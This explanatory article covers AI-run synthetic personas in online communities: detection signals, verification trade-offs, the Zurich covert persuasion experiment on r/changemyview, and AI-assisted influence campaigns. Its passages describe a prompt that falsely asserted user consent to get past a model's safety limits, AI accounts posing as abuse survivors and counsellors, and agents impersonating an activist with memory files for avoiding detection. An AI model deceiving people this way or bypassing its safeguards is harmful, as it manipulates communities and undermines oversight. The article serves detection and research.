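# AI agents and synthetic personas posing as people in online communities: detection and verification

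## Accounts that pretend to be people, and what a platform can check

Online communities, from hobby forums to large social networks, mostly let people take part under any name they like, so they have always had some accounts whose supposed owners do not exist. Older fake accounts could often be spotted because they repeated the same message or posted around the clock. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now keep to an invented biography and argue in the tone of the forum where they post. Communities can look for traces of software in what an account does (detection) or ask whoever is behind it for some proof (verification), which can range from solving a puzzle to showing a passport.

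A *social bot* is an automated account on a social platform, whether or not it uses a language model. Many are harmless. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) mentions bots that share news or handle customer service. A *synthetic persona* is an invented identity, with a name, a history and opinions, that software writes under while readers believe they are dealing with a real person. An *AI agent* is a language model that takes actions by itself, such as browsing, registering accounts, posting and replying. An agent can run a synthetic persona, but it can also do tasks that involve no deception, such as comparing shoe prices for its owner.

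In a *Sybil attack*, one operator controls many accounts that appear to be independent people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, introduced the term to computer security. A few paid workers with many phones can carry out such an attack without AI.

Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a post fits none of these categories, because the person exists, holds the opinion and is accountable for it. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* separates fully AI-generated posts from AI-assisted ones, which a model drafted, edited or rewrote with some human elements left in. But even a fully generated post may come from a real person using their real name. Much of the confusion about how many "bots" there are comes from treating counts of machine-written text as counts of fake people.

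### What language models changed

Online deception used to depend on human labour, which limited both its quality and its scale. An operator could run a few convincing accounts or many crude ones. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) attributes the change to AI output and behaviour becoming harder to tell from a person's and cheaper to produce.

AI accounts can now imitate particular people. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) describes a method in which a model is given a real user's persona and past messages, then writes new posts in that user's style. A moderator who looks for the polite, even prose of a chatbot will have trouble spotting an account that copies a regular member's spelling and irritable tone.

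Accounts are also cheap. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and a grey market sells those codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports a year of prices, up to July 2025, from an index that covers more than 500 sites. One verification cost $0.08 on average for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn. At those prices, verifying a thousand X accounts by phone costs about $100. Purchased numbers don't always work; when the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Prices also vary by country, averaging $0.26 across platforms in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. These prices don't include the cost of writing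 posts or maintaining the accounts.

### What a platform can observe

Ferrara lists the signals that early bot detection relied on, most of which are still in use: how often the account posts, how old it is, how many accounts it follows compared with how many follow it, how repetitive its text is, and whether it belongs to a tight cluster of accounts with few mutual ties to anyone else. A platform also sees the network address a request comes from and many details about the device, such as its browser version and screen size. Engineers call the combination of such details a fingerprint, because it is often distinctive enough to recognise the same device again.

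Each signal is useful, but an operator can alter all of them. The vendors in the Cambridge study route their traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin. They also sell both virtual phone numbers and numbers on physical SIM cards. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies the business service behind them, and many platforms block them, but a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier looks much like any customer's. Thales sells protection against bots, and its *Bad Bot Report* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to change their fingerprints, adjust their timing and switch methods when a defence stops them. Those attacks mostly hit banks, shops and travel sites, but the techniques are not specific to those businesses.

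Real people sometimes look like bots. An insomniac may post two hundred times in a night, and everyone in a student residence may share one network address.

A platform cannot see whether a person or a program is typing, or whether the person who registered an account is the one using it today. One operator may run two accounts with different phones, addresses and writing styles, and if the operator is careful, nothing in the data connects them. Links between accounts are probably the hardest signal to fake, because a network of personas has to act together to be useful, but these links appear only after the network has started operating.

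### Four claims a check can establish

A check described as "proving you are human" may establish any of four different things, and some of these require the user to give up much more privacy than others.

| Claim | Usual evidence | What the user gives up | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account does not look automated | Traffic, device details, posting patterns | Constant observation, mostly unnoticed | Whether a careful bot is imitating a person |
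| A person is present now | A puzzle, a fingerprint on a phone, a live selfie | Little if the check stays on the device; a face image if it goes to a server | Who posts a minute later, and how many accounts this person has |
| This person holds only one account | Enrolment with a body that recognises anyone who comes back | A lasting trace with that body, such as a document number or a body measurement | Whether the holder or a machine is using the account |
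| This is a named person | An identity document | Anonymity towards whoever keeps the record | Whether the named person writes the posts |

Verifying one of these claims does not necessarily establish the others. A site can know a customer's legal name and still let that customer open six accounts. A person who passed a passport check on Monday can hand the account to an agent on Tuesday. A site can also, in principle, learn that a member holds only one account without learning who the member is. Personhood credentials, a proposed way to prove anonymously that someone is a person, are based on this idea.

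Which claim a community needs to check depends on what it wants to prevent. A forum with a spam problem may need only the first. One that holds votes, or wants a banned member to stay banned, needs the third. The fourth poses the greatest risk to users, but it is also the easiest for an anxious institution to adopt because identity documents already exist. Adler and colleagues warn that institutions without better tools may link people's legal identities to a complete record of what they do online. Those harmed most would include people under oppressive governments who can speak only anonymously.

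Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" provides a theory for the third claim. It describes a network in which participants know each other only through messages. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, no one in such a network can tell whether two identities belong to different parties, except under conditions that no large system can meet.

A system can require every newcomer to spend some resource, for instance by solving a computational puzzle, but an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants. If the attacker's server is 500 times as fast as an honest user's old phone, the attacker can create 500 accounts, and a harder puzzle will exclude the phone user before it hinders the attacker. The system must also test everyone at the same moment, because otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to pass any number of tests one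 after another. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem, because if *q* vouchers are enough for admission, an attacker who gets *q* accounts accepted can admit as many more as they like.

Douceur adds that many systems implicitly rely on an authority. A system that identifies computers by network address relies on the organizations that assign the addresses, and one that uses keys built into devices relies on whoever vouches for the hardware. By the same reasoning, verification by text message relies on mobile carriers to keep phone numbers scarce, and the Cambridge prices show that they do little to keep them scarce.

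An authority solves the problem only if it can tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice someone has to do it by hand or in person. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Two kinds of error

Checks of the first kind, which judge an account by how it looks, can pass a fake as real (a false negative) or flag a real person as a bot (a false positive). A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how often each error occurs, because real people usually far outnumber fakes.

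Suppose a forum has 1,000,000 accounts, 2% of them synthetic (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), and a detector correctly classifies 98% of the synthetic accounts and 98% of the real ones. It flags 19,600 of the 20,000 synthetic accounts and misses 400. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 980,000 real accounts, which is another 19,600. Half the accounts it flags therefore belong to real people, even though the detector is 98% accurate.

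In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are synthetic, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of real people it flags, then the share of flagged accounts that really are fake is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

As fakes become rarer, real people make up a larger share of the accounts flagged. If 0.2% of accounts are synthetic, the same detector catches 1,960 fakes and wrongly flags 19,960 real people, about ten for every fake it catches.

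The obvious remedy is to flag a text only when the detector is very sure. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, a study of Reddit, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) counted a text as machine-written only if their detector put the probability at 0.99 or higher, and they excluded texts shorter than 250 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The length rule alone cut their 38 million comments to 9 million. This rule is sensible for research, but a moderator who adopted it would leave about three in four comments unexamined.

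Commercial detectors advertise much lower error rates. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that Pangram, a detection company, claims a false positive rate of 0.01% for its model. At that rate, testing one text from each of the forum's 980,000 real members would flag only 98 of them. But the rate applies to each text, and members write many. If each member had 100 posts tested and the errors were independent, each would have about a 1% chance of at least one false flag, and roughly 9,750 members would be flagged. A forum that bans on a single flag would wrongly ban all of them. If a flag only triggers a second check, the harm to each person is smaller, but they still have to complete the check.

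### How common such accounts are

The newest figures are for posts. In *Scrolling through ghosts*, Cui (2026) reports that GPTZero, another detection company, flagged 18% of posts on five networks as AI-written from July to October 2026, based on the feeds of people who use its browser extension. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, Spero (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 13.8% of about a million posts of more than 50 words as AI-generated. On Reddit, it classified 98.1% of replies as human-written and 11.6% of the posts that open a discussion as AI-generated.

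The two companies agree that LinkedIn has by far the highest share of machine-written text and that Reddit's share is low. Both sell detectors, and both samples consist of whatever people who install a detector happen to scroll past, so the overall percentages are weak evidence about any platform as a whole. La Cava and colleagues selected 51 Reddit communities, used data from 2022 to 2024, and found much less machine-written text. It was marginal overall, with a monthly peak of 8.46% in a forum for teenagers and never more than 1.28% in the main politics forum. Their strict threshold makes this a low estimate, and the data are now old. A small fraction of users often accounted for much of the machine-written text, which is equally consistent with automated accounts and with a few enthusiasts using a chatbot.

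None of the three figures is a count of accounts with no person behind them, and they can't simply be converted into one. LinkedIn has the most AI text, yet Spero notes that people there write under their real identities. A platform could have many AI-written posts but few fake members. It could also have many fake members but few posts flagged as AI-written, if the fakes write well enough to escape the detector. Adler and colleagues called in 2024 for standard methods of measuring how common fake accounts are, but there still seems to be no very reliable public figure for AI-run accounts.

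Bot traffic statistics do not fill the gap, although headlines often use them that way. Thales puts automated traffic at 53% of all web traffic in 2025. IBM's *The web's top user?* cites a June 2026 reading from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, that bots made 57.6% of requests. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a hostile blog post, objects that this reading covers only requests for web pages, and that about two thirds of all the traffic Cloudflare measures is still human. The level was similar in 2025, when people made just 43.5% of page requests, according to Cloudflare figures in PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*.

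These bot traffic figures all count requests, and Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any traffic that is not human. That includes search engines indexing pages, companies collecting text to train models, and assistants working for real people. One of IBM's researchers notes that a single question to a research agent can set off 20 searches. A crawler may fetch millions of pages without holding an account. A synthetic persona that posts twice a day through an ordinary browser makes very few requests, and the statistics may well record those as human.

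## The University of Zurich's covert experiment on a Reddit debate forum

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, without telling anyone there. Members post their opinions for others to argue against, and award a "delta" (Δ) to anyone whose reply changes their mind, even partly. The researchers wanted to know how often a language model could earn one.

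The forum bans undisclosed AI content. The researchers started with 34 accounts, but Reddit's filters hid 21 of them from other users within two weeks. The other 13 stayed active. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. The moderators later released an archive with Reddit's permission, but the copy analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) contains 1,532.

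### How the accounts produced a comment

Most public knowledge of the method comes from *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short unsigned write-up by the researchers. It describes six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, screened new posts and dropped any that needed knowledge of events after 2023, because the training data of at least one of the models ended there.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and readability.
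3. In the Personalization condition only, a "profiler" model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. A language model drafted 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament until one was left.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes and never under 10.

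A member of the team also read each comment to check that it was not harmful.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiler's instructions. For each trait, they list the permitted answers, including "unknown", and the clues to look for. For example, mentions of college or retirement suggest a user's age, and regional slang or a local sports team suggests their location. The instructions also tell the model, falsely, that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, Alpert and Adams (2025) interpret this as a way to get past the model's safety restrictions, which seems the most likely reason for including it.

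The comments often included a made-up life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account, flippitjiBBer, that posed as a man abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another, genevievestrome, posed as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as a domestic violence shelter worker. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) also listed a trauma counsellor and a patient whom a foreign hospital had treated badly. The write-up describes no separate step for inventing a biography, so the drafting models seem to have made up these stories reply by reply.

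To measure how common this was, Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label all 1,532 comments in the archive and checked samples by hand. About 43% of the comments made a first-person claim to some identity, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Only 4% cited formal credentials, so the typical false claim was of lived experience. The comments also relied on outside sources (75%) far more than human replies did in earlier studies of the forum. Jaidka and Ahmed treat the 93% rate of disagreement as another distinguishing feature of the comments, but that figure is weaker evidence because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post. They had no human comments from the same threads for comparison.

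### What the delta rates support

| Condition | What the drafting models worked from | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | The post and the poster's guessed traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community Aligned | The post, with a version of GPT-4o trained further on past replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
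| Human baseline | (direct replies by ordinary members) | 2.7% | 2–3% |

On these figures the AI accounts earned deltas at roughly three to six times the human rate.

Random assignment makes the comparison among the three AI conditions reasonably fair. The success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher when the AI used a profile of the poster, which was the most intrusive part of the study. If the three groups were about equal in size, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of nearly 10, so the experiment offers no real evidence that profiling helped. Training on the forum's winning replies seems to have made the comments less persuasive, but that condition used only GPT-4o, while the other two also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the training may not be the cause.

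The comparison with people is weaker because posts weren't randomly assigned to a human or an AI. Members choose what to answer, and many of their replies are presumably quick, whereas each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts, and the median length of these comments was 226 words. The AI comments also arrived early, when a poster is more likely to be reading, although the researchers report that the AI's advantage held after they controlled for timing.

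A tougher comparison in the write-up uses only members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The Personalization rate would rank in the 99th percentile of those members, and in the 98th among "experts" who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. That is a striking result for 2024 models, but about one expert in fifty did better, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the accounts surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

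Deleted posts are a bigger problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If posters who were unmoved or irritated were more likely to delete their posts, this inflates the success rate. Counting every discarded post as a failure would cut the combined rate from about 15% to about 7%, again assuming equal groups. The researchers' own totals give a similar figure. In a Reddit comment quoted by 404 Media, they mention 137 deltas, which is 7.7% of 1,783 comments. Even 7% is more than twice the human baseline, and it is unclear from the write-up whether that baseline also excludes deleted posts. The accounts therefore probably still did better than the average member, but "three to six times" is not a reliable estimate of the difference.

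Alpert and Adams also object that the experiment did not control for bots or trolls, so the models may have been persuading other models. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) adds that the comparison assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI to improve their arguments. If other members did so successfully, though, their deltas would raise the "human" baseline and make the AI accounts' lead look smaller than it was.

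The experiment also cannot show whether good arguments or false testimony changed people's minds. The write-up describes no condition in which the models had to argue without an invented past, so a poster may have awarded a delta for a sound point or for an invented survivor's story. It also reports no follow-up on whether posters kept their new opinions. The lack of follow-up matters because *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks barely moved attitudes.

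### Who noticed

*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) attributes the figure of 21 hidden accounts to the researchers. Reddit had "shadowbanned" these accounts, so their users could still read the forum and post, but nobody else could see their posts. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a Reddit spokesperson likewise said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Yet Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, wrote that the company had not known about the project. Both statements can be true if the filters caught the accounts one at a time and nobody connected them.

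Neither statement identifies the signals that led to the detection of the 21 accounts. Alpert and Adams call it an unanswered question why Reddit banned the other 13 only after the moderators complained. Part of the answer may be that those accounts posted little. The researchers reported 10 to 15 comments a day, which must be the total for all 13, since 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day. The forum gets about 7,000 comments a day.

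The write-up omits the shadowbans, so anyone relying on it alone would not learn that an automated filter had already stopped most of the accounts. It reports that members "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and presents this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

The members' silence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who suspected an account had a reason not to say so publicly. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the forum's Rule 3 did not stop anyone from discussing the fake accounts in that thread, so members evidently expected such comments to break the rule. The moderators themselves seem to have learned of the experiment from the researchers' message in March 2025, and they mentioned no earlier reports from members in their announcement.

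Requiring proof that a person was present would probably not have stopped the experiment, because a researcher was already reading each comment and could also have solved a puzzle or scanned a fingerprint for each account. Limiting each person to one account would have done more, because it would have cut the number of accounts from 34 to the number of people on the team.

### Can people recognise a model in conversation?

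Controlled studies are better evidence of whether people can recognize an AI than the lack of comment on the forum. Most are versions of the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a version run by Jones and Bergen, in which each interrogator talked to a person and a model side by side for five minutes and then chose which one was the person. The study's 284 participants acted as interrogators or human partners over eight rounds.

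Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was told to play a persona, according to the summary in *Who are you?* (2026). Guessing would give 50%, so the model seemed more human to them than the real people did. The instructions mattered a great deal. With the older GPT-4, Jones and Bergen's best prompt convinced interrogators only 49.7% of the time, while human participants convinced them 66% of the time. Neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted who would judge well, so a moderator who uses chatbots every day may not judge much better than one who doesn't.

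A newer test in Finnish had a similar outcome. *Cultural Competence in Context*, published in September 2026, preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance, partly because the model would struggle with Finnish language and culture. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges stayed undecided. With so few games, their true accuracy could lie anywhere between about a third and somewhat over 60%, but the study gives no sign that a smaller language protects a community.

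These judges had advantages that forum members lack. They knew they might be talking to a machine, and they could ask it anything. A member of r/changemyview is thinking about the argument and may read only one comment from an account. But a suspicious member can check whether the stories in an account's history agree, which an interrogator cannot do. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) argues more generally that the classic Turing test covers only a small part of natural conversation. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to a forum, but they give little reason to rely on members to spot a careful persona by reading its comments.

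### The dispute over consent

A University of Zurich ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called this one "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's advice is not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rules and told nobody about the study until they had finished collecting data. Their write-up nevertheless describes the study as approved. The CMV Mod Team also said that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their plan to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

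The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to tell the members about it. They apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study, pointing out that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views and that a team member had checked every comment. Ho quotes them as saying that "an unaware setting was necessary". Their main argument was that participants who know about an experiment behave differently from people who don't know anyone is trying to persuade them, and that real manipulators won't ask for consent.

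The moderators replied that they would have refused permission and that people do not come to the forum to debate with AI or to be experimented on. They filed a complaint asking the university to advise against publication, apologise publicly, review how the study had been approved and require moderators' permission for such work in future. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first but objects to those who manipulate its members.

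Much of the disagreement is about whether the researchers could have learned the same thing with consent. The moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. As Alpert and Adams describe that design, recruited testers judge the replies, so it cannot show whether the original poster would have been persuaded. The later experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) came closer to the Zurich conditions, since participants agreed to take part but were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The claim that deception was necessary therefore depends on the value of studying people who don't know they are in a study, which consent rules out. It is not obvious that this value was enough to justify the deception.

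In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said researchers may skip consent only if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission as well, just as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils. Hurst thought the invented trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but admitted that a committee might not have foreseen it.

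The two sides also disagreed about harm, though neither offered measurements. In its reply to the complaint, the university called the risks minimal and relayed the researchers' view that the bot "did little harm". Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, saw lost trust as the damage and asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members suspected they were arguing with bots.

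The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised to coordinate with communities before future experiments. It argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate and said it had no power to block them. The moderators then told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Two days later Lee called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the remaining accounts. Within days the researchers dropped their plan to publish. They later apologised for the distress and said they had permanently stopped using the data. One of them told a colleague, whose account appears in The Atlantic, that the team was by then receiving death threats.

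Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) list the warning, the bans and the withdrawn draft among the consequences, and mention no lawsuit. Other researchers have proposed places to run such experiments openly. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025), which cites the Zurich case, describes a separate platform where people and AI accounts can talk for research. Outsiders cannot recalculate the Zurich experiment's success rates because the archived comments are not labeled with the condition or model that produced them.

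## Networks of fake people in political influence campaigns

Most public knowledge of how covert political campaigns use language models comes from the companies that sell the models. Unlike the Zurich researchers, the people who run these campaigns don't publish their methods, but many of them reveal their methods in what they type into a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic look for such customers, ban them and describe the cases in threat reports.

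### The Russian and Iranian cases of October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, released on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to draft emails pitching the articles to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared under the seven names between July 2025 and October 2026. About a dozen mostly small or midsize outlets published them, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two of the outlets. The British site Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists.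 Another persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before they appear.

The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the comments cast the United States as the aggressor, questioned whether Israel was a reliable ally and presented Iran as a victim standing up to pressure. The comments drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI could not identify the operators, but thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire.

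The Russian operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They mostly used ChatGPT for office work, especially writing progress reports for a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a "Social Research Center" that they apparently controlled through a fake persona named Mia Clark. The centre's local staff did real research and seem not to have known who employed them. The operators also had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

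In their reports, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI warned that the operators sometimes claimed credit for things they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence of success, but the press coverage supports at least part of this account.

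OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity on one platform that never spread beyond the campaign's own accounts) to 6. Bot Mutiny rates the Russian operation 5, the Iranian articles 4 and the Iranian comments 2. The scale measures how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The same Iranian operators, using the same model, reached much further with articles under seven bylines than with batches of comments. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and it finds that those that place material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts.

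### Cases closer to a network of personas

Anthropic described an earlier, more automated operation in 2025. A commercial operator used Claude, Anthropic's model, to coordinate more than 100 social media accounts that promoted paying clients' political narratives. The trade site Candid.Technology adds that the operator kept a record of each persona's traits and past interactions, and instructed the accounts to reply with humour or sarcasm when other users called them bots. At least four campaigns used the network.

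Anthropic (2026) covers several newer cases in its September threat report, including an operation that impersonated an Iranian activist. Its operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, told it that it was now him, and let it hold political conversations with his contacts from a cloned account. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group, and found that at least four of those involved worked for media outlets of the group's political wing. Their shared agent kept long-term memory files with approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, so it could continue producing content without a person directing each session. But the operation also had managers, editors who corrected the content, and a committee that approved it. Anthropic rated the operation's reach at 2 and could not confirm how much genuine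 engagement it drew.

One person in rural Bangladesh ran another operation, rotating through 29 Claude accounts. The operator used one script to request batches of 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 image descriptions, all favouring the Awami League party, and another to schedule the finished videos on YouTube. The operator produced at least 300 false stories. Anthropic rated the operation at 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms. That rating seems high, since Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

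In Kenya, one operator asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised a minister for stopping an electricity price rise. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands. Anthropic concluded that the political tweets circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers, and rated the campaign at 1.

The companies caught these operators largely because they could read what the operators typed. Three Iranian state-aligned users hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from), but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut helped get them caught.

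These threat reports are biased evidence because each company sees only its own customers, and careless ones are presumably easier to catch. An operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no conversations for a company to read. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that Chinese strategy for covert online work emphasises such locally run models. The reports therefore show what some operators do, but not how common such campaigns are or how well the most careful ones work.

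### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that influence campaigns are moving from botnets that repeat slogans towards malicious AI swarms. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties, some of which already appear in the cases above.

| Property of a swarm | Closest documented case | How far it is shown |
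|---|---|---|
| Keeps lasting identities and memory | The persona records of the 2025 network; the memory files of the MEK-linked agent | Clearly |
| Works towards shared goals while varying tone and content | More than 100 accounts under Claude's direction in 2025; the Kenyan batches of 50 tweets | Mostly, with goals set by people |
| Adapts in real time to engagement, the platform and human replies | The MEK-linked agent's live conversations | Mainly in replies to individuals |
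| Needs little human oversight | The Bangladeshi scripts | Partly; the scripts repeated a fixed routine |
| Can work across platforms | The Bangladeshi videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Clearly, but older campaigns did this too |

Real-time adaptation would most change how these campaigns work, but it is also where the evidence is thinnest. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms of agents that run millions of small experiments on their messages and, within moments, spread the versions that get the best response. They also expect agents to map who talks to whom, pick out receptive communities and remain there for months. One operator could direct thousands of personas by sending occasional updates and leaving each agent to adjust to its surroundings.

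None of the cases combines all five properties. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in October that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from AI-assisted writing and from personas that people manage centrally, and they expect mixtures of human and AI work to come first. The Iranian and Russian campaigns of 2026 fit that expectation well, since people invented the journalists, chose the targets and used the model to save time.

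The main harm the *Science* paper predicts is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and give more weight to ten strangers who agree than to one person who repeats a claim ten times. If one operator runs the accounts of all ten strangers, readers count one opinion as ten. This kind of Sybil attack distorts people's sense of what others think, and it could work even if every post were reasonable and true.

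### Detecting coordination

An operator who wants to create false consensus must make several accounts push in the same direction, and investigators can look for that. Instead of judging one account at a time, as a bot classifier does, they compare accounts with each other. Schroeder and colleagues summarise the principle as a search for activity so similar that independent accounts are unlikely to have produced it. In practice the search has five steps:

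1. Record each account's traces, such as the links, phrases, hashtags and images it posts, what it reposts, and when.
2. Compare every pair of accounts and count the traces they share. A link that everyone posted should count for little.
3. Work out how much overlap chance alone would produce, and connect only the pairs that go well beyond it.
4. Look for clusters of connected accounts.
5. Have people review each cluster before anyone acts on it.

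Suppose a forum has 10,000 active accounts, and each shared 20 different links last month from a pool of 2,000. If accounts chose independently and every link were equally popular, two accounts that shared *a* and *b* links out of *N* would on average have

$$\frac{ab}{N}=\frac{20\times 20}{2{,}000}=0.2$$

links in common. The chance that a given pair has three or more in common is about 0.09%, which sounds suspicious. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so some 44,000 pairs would share three or more links by pure coincidence. A moderator who acted on three shared links would mostly accuse innocent people. For eight or more links, the chance for one pair is about 2 in a trillion, and the chance of finding even one such pair anywhere on the forum is roughly 1 in 8,000.

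Suppose the software finds that accounts A, B and C each have at least nine links in common with one another, while D and E share eight. It groups them into two clusters. A reviewer sees that A, B and C were all created in the same week, post within minutes of each other and have no other interests. D and E are volunteers at the same animal shelter who share everything in its newsletter. The software was right to group the accounts this way, since neither group chose its links independently, but the number of shared links doesn't show whether the accounts belong to real people.

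OpenAI's June 2026 threat report describes how the company linked two groups of X accounts through their behaviour. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that wrote posts for the first group criticising American tariffs and technology policy. The second group falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of its posts appeared to contain text from OpenAI's models, so the company could not connect the groups through its own records. However, accounts in the second group reposted material from the first, and on one occasion accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI then checked every account that had quoted the post, and all of them looked fake. They were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted very little. X had already suspended them, apparently on its own evidence.

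OpenAI had a stake in this case because it was a target, but it rated the campaign's reach at only 1. One account had posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but OpenAI judged this insufficient to link the two operations.

### Why the method is getting weaker

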